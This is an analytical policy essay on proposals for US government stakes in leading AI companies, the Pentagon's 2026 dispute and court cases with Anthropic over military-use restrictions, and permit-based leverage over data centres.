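In 2026, after the Intel deal, a senator, the president and OpenAI all discussed giving the government stakes in the leading AI developers, which are worth many times what Intel was. Under the smallest proposal, a company would give away 5% of its shares, while the largest would require every large AI company to hand over half.

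### The talks about a 5% stake

White House officials had been discussing government stakes in AI companies with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year when the idea became public in June 2026, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares, which an investment fund would use to give Americans part of the industry's profits. In a policy paper that April, OpenAI had described a similar "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay its returns to households. President Trump confirmed on 5 June that officials were considering stakes, and described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies".

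On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake. The company also wanted other American developers to give similar stakes, but it was unclear whether they would agree, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Deutscher (2026) noted in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that the talks were at an early stage and that the plan may need an act of Congress.

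Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. It had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). But it has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, so it doesn't oppose public ownership in principle. Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not immediately comment on the July report. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has called for federal payments to people who lose their jobs to AI, but the government could make those payments without owning shares.

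Trump returned to the subject in a TIME interview published on 1 October, and ruled out nationalising the leading developers. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the end of October, the proposals for a public fund had still not been carried out, as Hornstein noted in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

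### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, introduced a much more drastic plan on 18 June. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) would impose a tax that companies could pay only in their own shares. The payment would have to leave a new federal fund owning 50% of the company.

Each company would issue new shares to the fund. A company with 10 billion shares would issue another 10 billion, so existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any class with extra votes. A company that issued too few shares would owe enough additional shares to bring the fund's total to 60%.

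The tax would apply once to the shares that exist when it takes effect, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would owe the fund an equal number. A developer that sold $60 billion of new stock to pay for computing would have to give the fund another $60 billion of stock for free. That would make it much more expensive for developers to raise the private capital they now depend on.

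The bill covers any company, not just AI developers, that receives over $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment that go into them, advanced robotics, or "AI services". "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. Nvidia would therefore owe half its shares, and so would the AI businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

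Those four would first have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. A firm in any other line of business could not own an AI company, share directors with it or enter a joint venture with it. Google's search advertising business and Meta's social networks could no longer own and fund an AI developer, although they could still buy its services. The separation would weaken the developers' bargaining position more than the share transfer would, because it would cut them off from the profits that let them refuse public money.

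A seven-member commission would control the fund's votes. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed, who would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections, so a future president might be able to replace them at will.

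Half of the votes would let the commission block anything that needed shareholders' approval. It could usually win votes too, because many small investors don't take part. But shareholders don't ordinarily vote on whether to release a model, so the commission would influence releases mainly through the boards.

That influence could be undermined by a clause that bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. The commission could press OpenAI alone to delay a dangerous model, but if it pressed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay together, the companies could argue that this was coordination. A developer has the most reason to resist a delay that its rivals don't face.

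Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could at first pay every American more than $1,000 a year. This assumes an annual payout of 5%, or $350 billion. But the fund would own shares rather than cash, and developers that spend all they earn on computing pay no dividends. The bill says that payouts shall not require the fund to sell its shares. Unless the companies started distributing profits, or the commission chose to sell shares and give up votes, households would get much less than $1,000.

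The summary also argues that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. This is right in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But the public would also lose, because payments to households would shrink with the value of the fund.

The bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto the bill. He said in June that he and Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics, though he has never endorsed taking half of any company.

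### The price of buying control

Without a gift or a compulsory transfer, the government would have to buy shares at roughly the market price. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Anthropic's valuation is less definite. In November it set the terms of its stock market listing, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives a target valuation of up to $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gives $1.4 trillion for the same offer. The difference probably depends on whether the valuation includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later.

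The federal government funds about $185 billion of research and development a year, based on the 0.63% share of GDP that NCSES reported for 2024. Congress seems likely to give the Pentagon about $1 trillion for 2027.

| Purchase | Price | Compared with a year of federal research funding | Compared with a year of defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | 23% | 4% |
| 5% of Anthropic | $51–70 billion | 28–38% | 5–7% |
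| 51% of OpenAI | $435 billion | 2.3 times | 43% |
| 51% of Anthropic | $520–714 billion | 2.8–3.9 times | 52–71% |
| 51% of both | $955 billion–$1.15 trillion | 5.2–6.2 times | 95–115% |

Majority stakes in these two companies would therefore cost about as much as the government spends on the armed forces in a year. The price would probably be higher, since buyers of listed companies often pay around 30% above the market price to gain control, and investors would ask for more once they knew the government was buying.

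The government could instead buy newly issued shares, as it did from Intel. If it invests *I* in a company worth *V*, it owns a fraction *s* = *I* / (*V* + *I*), so a stake of *s* requires an investment of *I* = *sV* / (1 − *s*). A 5% stake in OpenAI would require $45 billion, and a 51% stake would require $887 billion. The larger amount is more than OpenAI is worth because the government's money would add to the company's value. That purchase would leave OpenAI with more cash than the four largest private spenders plan to invest in 2026.

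The comparison with annual budgets exaggerates the cost in one respect. A government that buys shares owns an asset it might later sell at a profit, whereas money spent on an aircraft carrier is gone. The government could also borrow most of the purchase price. The final cost of control depends on how the government uses it.

Suppose the government buys 51% of Anthropic for $520 billion, then imposes a rule about releases that lowers the company's value by 5%, or $51 billion. The government's shares lose $26 billion and the other shareholders lose $25 billion. The government could instead pay Anthropic about $51 billion to accept the same rule, without buying any shares. That would cost the Treasury more in the end, but it would require only a tenth of the money up front and would not expose taxpayers to the rest of Anthropic's business. Buying control makes sense mainly if officials expect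 to make many decisions that they cannot specify in a contract now.

Prices are also unstable. In August investors expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $2 trillion, but by late October they expected $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). If these figures count shares in the same way as the $1.4 trillion reported in November, the price of a majority stake fell by about $300 billion in three months, more than forty times what the government spends on AI in a year. A slump could make a majority stake affordable, though the company may then need rescuing, which would be a different deal from buying a stake in a healthy company.

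### Why a majority of shares might not be enough

Some shares carry more votes than others. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has around 60% of the votes, because nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each. Someone who bought 51% of Meta's shares from other shareholders would have less than a quarter of the votes and could not remove him.

Ordinary shareholders have little power to choose directors at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with the right to appoint the board of the business. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Rajiv Singh writes in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that investors in Anthropic's listing were buying shares without control. A government that bought 51% of either company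 on the market would still need the foundation or the trust to give up its rights in order to control the board. Neither could simply sell those rights to the highest bidder, because each exists to protect a stated mission.

S. 4825 addresses some of this. The fund would get half of the ordinary shares and half of each special class, and the bill overrides any company rule that limits the issue of new shares. *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the plan, objects that it bypasses the votes that boards and shareholders normally hold before a company issues stock. Rights that are not attached to shares, such as a nonprofit's contractual rights, might survive the transfer.

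A government that won control of the board would still have to deal with the company's suppliers. Singh reports that Anthropic has nearly $901 billion of infrastructure commitments, almost as much as the lower estimate of its value. The new owner would take on those contracts and would need the same suppliers to keep the models running. Google and Nvidia, which both supply Anthropic with computing, are among the investors that agreed in advance to buy shares in its listing. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's technology under their 2025 agreement, so it would keep rights to some of what OpenAI makes, whoever owned OpenAI.

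The researchers could also leave. A majority shareholder can dismiss a chief executive but can't make anyone work for the replacement. OpenAI's board had full legal control when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft.

### Compensation and the tax argument

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually set this at fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. If Congress seized 51% of OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would therefore owe roughly the sums in the table, and the bill grows whenever investors become more optimistic about the companies. When Anthropic was worth a few billion dollars, Congress could have paid for a 51% stake in the company with a small part of the defence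 budget.

The president could not avoid this by acting alone. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. Officials also could not count on talk of a seizure to lower the price, since courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the planned seizure.

The Fifth Amendment is a much weaker barrier to regulation than to taking shares. Since its 1978 decision in *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court has weighed the economic harm of a rule against its purpose, and owners whose property loses only part of its value rarely win. Congress could require developers to test models before release and would probably owe them nothing, even if the requirement cost each one $50 billion. High valuations therefore protect the companies from government ownership far more than from rules on what they release.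 A government that wants a veto over releases rather than profits has a strong reason not to buy shares at all.

Supporters of the Sanders bill argue that the government would owe no compensation because the transfer is a tax. Sanders called it a tax on "the stock" from the start, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, and the Supreme Court has said that ordinary taxes are not takings. The bill also seems worded to avoid a second objection. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning property, among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill describes its levy as an excise on "systemically important AI activity", and an excise on an activity is exempt from that rule.

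Calling the transfer a tax may not be enough to protect it in court. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking, even though the growers kept a claim on some of the proceeds. An AI company would likewise have to hand over a particular asset, with votes and board seats attached, and could not pay in money instead. The court has also long said that a tax could be so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation.

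Supporters could reply that the growers gave up raisins they already owned, whereas here the company issues new shares and no investor loses any. The distinction has merit, but investors would still lose half of their claim on the company, and a court might well consider that economic effect. Congress could make the law less vulnerable to this challenge by letting companies pay in cash instead, but rich companies might then do so, giving the government money but no shareholder votes.

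Supporters also make a moral argument that doesn't depend on calling the measure a tax. The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource that derives its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, which companies used without permission or payment. On this view, the companies owe the public a debt. That might justify a public share in the profits, but it does not obviously justify 50% rather than 5%, or a tax on companies that make servers and robots. The argument also has little force in a Fifth Amendment case, because the public as a whole has no recognised property right in its collective knowledge.

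### Shares as a gift

OpenAI's proposal avoids all of these difficulties, because the government owes no compensation for shares that a company gives away, and Congress need not appropriate any money. If every leading developer gave 5% of its shares, the public would share in gains that now go mainly to founders, staff and investors. Kalash argues that this could give the companies a legitimacy they badly lack, because people are more likely to tolerate a technology that may take their jobs if they own some of it.

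A company might give away $43 billion as a form of insurance. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Kalash thinks that giving up a small amount of equity may be cheaper than facing punitive rules, antitrust action or a forced break-up later. If a company risks losing half of its shares, as under the Sanders bill, giving away 5% would pay for itself if it lowered that risk by about ten percentage points.

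Unlike in the earlier grant example, here the company gives something to the government, which may accept conditions in return, even unwritten ones. Kalash warns that once the public holds a developer's shares, officials might hesitate to investigate it, make it liable for harm or break it up. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* similarly objects that a government shareholder would protect incumbents and the well-connected from new competitors. OpenAI wants its rivals to give shares too, which would partly address the concern about favouritism, since a government with equal stakes in all of them has no reason to favour one. But the government would have more reason to protect the whole group from newcomers and costly rules.

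The conflict between owning part of OpenAI and regulating it seems small. If a safety rule took 10% off OpenAI's value, a government with 5% of the company would lose about $4.3 billion, which is trivial beside annual federal spending of around $7 trillion. Washington also already shares in companies' success by taxing their profits at 21%, yet it regulates them. Norway owns two thirds of its main oil company, Equinor, and still taxes oil profits at 78%.

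The danger is greater when the stake is larger and more of the public knows about it. Under the Sanders plan, a rule that cut the value of all AI companies by 10% would reduce the fund by $700 billion and its annual payout by $35 billion, or about $100 for every American. Politicians would have to defend the rule to voters who had received a smaller cheque. The plan's directors, who must promote safety, might be less inclined than ordinary investors to protect profits, but Congress would still feel the pressure.

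Kalash's remedy is to make government stakes passive. A fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI would hold the shares. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any board members would be independent and have a narrow financial mandate. The companies would get no immunity from antitrust or liability law, no preference in government contracts and no promise of rescue. These rules would probably reduce the conflict, though elected officials would still know what the shares were worth.

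A fund that cannot vote would also give the government no control over decisions such as whether OpenAI releases a model, however large its holding. Giving the fund voting rights would bring back the dangers that Kalash wants to avoid. An administration that accepts 5% on passive terms should treat the stake as a source of revenue and find other ways to influence what developers do.

### Investing before companies are rich

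Governments can buy influence far more cheaply when companies are young. A founder who doesn't yet have other backers will accept terms they would reject ten years later. China has invested in AI for more than a decade through government-backed venture capital funds, and these investments often give the state rights over certain decisions. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture capital, which found that 71% had received the government's money first. Private investors may have taken the government's investment as a sign of official approval.

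The United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign AI. That is about $675 million, which would buy less than 0.1% of Anthropic. It could instead buy 5% stakes in 27 start-ups worth $500 million each.

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI shows what an early investor can gain. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. A 5% stake in OpenAI would now cost more than 40 times that sum. But OpenAI had no products in 2019, and Microsoft could have lost all its money. A public fund that invests in dozens of start-ups might also miss the one that matters.

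## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. It later demanded that Anthropic drop its remaining limits on how the military could use the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 officials moved to bar it from far more business than the agreement covered. The dispute tests whether the government can use a contract to control a developer that can afford to lose it.

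### What the agreements were worth

The Pentagon made similar agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and xAI in July, each also worth up to $200 million. The combined $800 million was a ceiling, as in most of the federal AI contracts described earlier. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed only about $2 million immediately.

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of the company's annualized revenue in February 2026, which was about $14 billion. By April, annualized revenue was over $30 billion, which cut the share to about 0.3%, and revenue has kept growing. In November, Anthropic sought a stock market valuation of at least $1 trillion, about ten thousand times the agreement's yearly maximum.

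Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for AI models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their models for $1. Google then asked 47 cents per agency, and xAI asked 42 cents for 18 months.

Developers evidently wanted the government as a customer for later benefits rather than immediate payments. An agency that gets used to a model may pay full price later, and its approval reassures other cautious buyers. But an agency paying $1 has almost no money to withhold, so it can threaten only the company's reputation and hopes of future sales. Agencies could also replace any one of these suppliers cheaply while several were nearly free.

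Military work made the Pentagon and Anthropic more dependent on each other. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, and defence contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government. Replacing Claude would take time, and Anthropic stood to lose the contractors' business as well as the Pentagon's.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

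The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the events, most of which are undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract; Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

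In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

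Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

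Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that bars or limits a supplier's products in government work, including work by other contractors.

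Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered his department to designate the company and announced that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

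The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two separate laws. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) reported that such penalties had previously been used against companies from rival countries, such as China's Huawei.

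On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Two days earlier he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a memo. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found the email and the memo hard to reconcile. The email suggests that officials still wanted Claude and thought they might get it on acceptable terms.

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other work. Using it would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which, as Lin pointed out, contradicts calling it a danger. An order might also have failed in court, because the Act's regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued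 that its two restrictions were such terms. Even if the order had succeeded, the Pentagon would have depended on an unwilling company for every new version of the model.

### How a designation reaches other business

The designation kept Anthropic out of the Pentagon's national security systems as both a contractor and a subcontractor. Days later, the department's chief information officer told officials to remove Claude within 180 days and write the ban into contracts with defence suppliers. The Pentagon had been using the government version of Claude through other companies' platforms, so those companies had to change their products too.

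Government lawyers later described a narrower ban in court. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they conceded contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

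In early March contractors had only Hegseth's announcement to rely on, and it contained no such exceptions. A company that earns billions from the Pentagon would probably replace a piece of software rather than risk the defence secretary enforcing the announcement as written. Anthropic could therefore lose customers because of the threat, even where the government had no legal power to interfere.

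Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for a non-military project at the Food and Drug Administration. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the dispute, and investors raised similar concerns. Trade associations told the court that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

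Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California under oath that, if all the measures took full effect, it expected its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients to fall by 50% to 100%. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the maximum annual revenue from the Pentagon agreement.

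Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said the designation had already cost it billions. The sworn figure, however, is a forecast of losses that the courts have partly prevented. On 26 March, four weeks after Trump's order, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, so nobody has observed the full ban's effect over a year.

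The government argued that Anthropic's growth in the spring showed it had suffered no lasting stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. But the injunction did not cover the designation under the other law, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May while that designation was still in force. A ban limited to the Pentagon's supply chain evidently did not deter investors. The larger danger came from measures the courts have blocked, which reached civilian agencies and Anthropic's unrelated business with military contractors.

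| Measure | What it would cut off | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the 2025 agreement | Up to $100 million a year | The Pentagon may do this lawfully |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Work on national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 Supply Chain Security Act | Use of Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain | The appeals court upheld it |
| Trump's order | Sales to every federal agency | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
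| Hegseth's announcement | All business with military contractors | Lin blocked it |

### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law must be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, while the challenge under Section 3252 belonged in an ordinary trial court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising the government, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. Nothing in the law let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

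The government's evidence in that case was thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

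The Washington appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war.

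On 25 September the court upheld that designation two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch. But the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely.

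The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, which is narrower, so both decisions about the designations could be right. The courts disagree more directly about why officials acted. Lin found that officials were retaliating for public criticism, while the majority found that they excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential.

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law targets deceit. It lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and in her view a company that openly enforces its contract does neither. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection.

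On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### Whether a supplier should limit lawful military use

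Hegseth argued that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and officials who answer to an elected president choose among the lawful options. If a supplier can add its own prohibitions, a private executive gains a say in those choices. A commander might also have to check whether a lawful use of the software breaches its contract.

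Michael gave two examples of this danger. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

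In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) set out the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court majority shared this worry and described a "deeply sobering" prospect of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

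Anthropic replied that it was not trying to make military decisions. It had already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation Michael cited. A manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose has a good reason to say so in the contract, particularly when a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a use could be lawful merely because legislators had not foreseen what AI could do.

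Anthropic's lawyers also told the appeals court that the government had a simpler remedy, since the Pentagon can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The government's argument is convincing as a reason to buy from someone else. A military that expects to use a model for all lawful purposes shouldn't have to accept one whose maker forbids some of them. But the argument doesn't justify everything the government did. Declining to renew one agreement would have left Claude inside contractors' products, so the Pentagon also needed some way to keep it out of those. However, government lawyers said the department could tell contractors not to use Claude without relying on the Section 3252 designation. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review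 of every use. That preference might explain removing Claude from all military systems, but not forbidding a contractor to use it in a civilian business.

The risk from new versions applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque. A developer that signs an "all lawful uses" clause could still train its next model to refuse some lawful uses. The Pentagon already tests each version before installing it.

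### What the pressure obtained

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiations, before anyone had threatened it, when it wanted a place on the Pentagon's new platform. Neither the ultimatum nor the designation got it to accept "all lawful uses", and both courts treated its refusal as continuing.

The earlier bargaining example included only one drawback of accepting terms, lost profit. Anthropic would probably have lost little revenue by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and would have kept a customer. It refused on the grounds that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected that accepting would drive away staff or customers who had chosen it for its caution. Neither harm appears in the company's accounts, and a larger contract might not have made up for them.

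Anthropic must have thought refusing was worth a considerable risk. If it expected to lose $3 billion of revenue under the full ban and gave the courts an even chance of blocking it, the expected loss was $1.5 billion, or 15 times the agreement's yearly ceiling. This is only an illustration, since revenue is not profit and nobody has published the company's own estimate of its chances in court. A fast-growing company with willing investors can bear a loss of this size, which would have ruined most defence contractors.

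The government's lawyers may have weakened the threat afterwards by telling Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin concluded that the company could not have avoided punishment just by accepting the terms on 27 February. A threat gives a company no reason to give in if it expects to be punished either way.

The Pentagon had more success with Anthropic's rivals. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and xAI agreed to all lawful uses in the week of the ultimatum. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly through a technical "safety layer". In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". Whether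 OpenAI gave the Pentagon much more than Anthropic had offered depends on how OpenAI and the Pentagon interpret those clauses.

The government did not need a large payment to get these terms because it had several developers to choose from, and each could gain a customer if a competitor refused. This leverage would be much weaker if one developer had a model that the others could not match.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model available for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials, gave government partners access, and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Press reports in the California case said that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a security risk a month earlier. Amodei also discussed working together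 on Mythos with senior White House officials.

The government therefore did not lose all access to Anthropic's models. In April, officials were letting employees and contractors keep using Claude while Lin's injunction was in place, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The Pentagon nonetheless reaffirmed the designation in early June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. It is giving up a model whose abilities Hegseth had praised, and the department and its contractors bear the delay and expense of replacing it.

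The appeals court's decision may matter more to other companies than to Anthropic. Henderson warned that whichever developer replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A developer with less money than Anthropic that has just won its first military contract would find the prospect of losing contractors' business much harder to ignore.

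An AI developer might stay away from military work, as Intel did in the 1980s. This would not protect it completely, because contractors could still build its model into military systems and officials could then designate the developer a supply chain risk. But it would have less revenue at stake, and the government would have lost a possible supplier.

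## Land, electricity and permission to release models

An AI developer can avoid military work, but it can't train or run a model without chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. Officials have a say over the building and the electricity, however rich the company is. Heavy investment might therefore make developers more dependent on official permission even as it frees them from needing public money. A company that has invested $50 billion in a single site has more to lose from a refused permit than one that rents a few racks of servers.

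The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar pattern in foreign mines and oil fields in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a company digs a mine, it can compare countries and hold out for good terms. Afterwards it can't take the mine away, so the host government can raise its demands. A data centre is only partly like a mine, because most of the money goes into servers, which can be moved, rather than into the building and its power lines.

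### What six months of delay costs

At Alphabet's ratio of equipment to buildings, a $50 billion site has $32.5 billion of servers and networking equipment, which last six years, and $17.5 billion of buildings, which last between seven and 40. If the buildings last 20 years and everything loses value evenly, a delay of *T* years uses up

*T* × ($32.5 billion / 6 + $17.5 billion / 20).

Half a year therefore costs about $2.7 billion in equipment and $0.4 billion in buildings, or $3.1 billion in all. The total depends little on how long the buildings are assumed to last. It would be $4.0 billion with a life of seven years and $2.9 billion with a life of 40 years.

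The company loses this much only if it has installed everything and can't switch it on. If it learns of the delay early, it can order the servers later, and may then get better chips for the same price. If the servers have already arrived, it may be able to use them at another site.

| What happens to the servers | Loss on servers | Loss on buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stand idle for six months | $2.7 billion | $0.4 billion | $3.1 billion |
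| Half go to another site | $1.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| The company orders them six months later | $0 | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |

Companies can't always postpone purchases or move to another site. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter, some of which it presumably can't postpone. Other sites may have no spare power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in.

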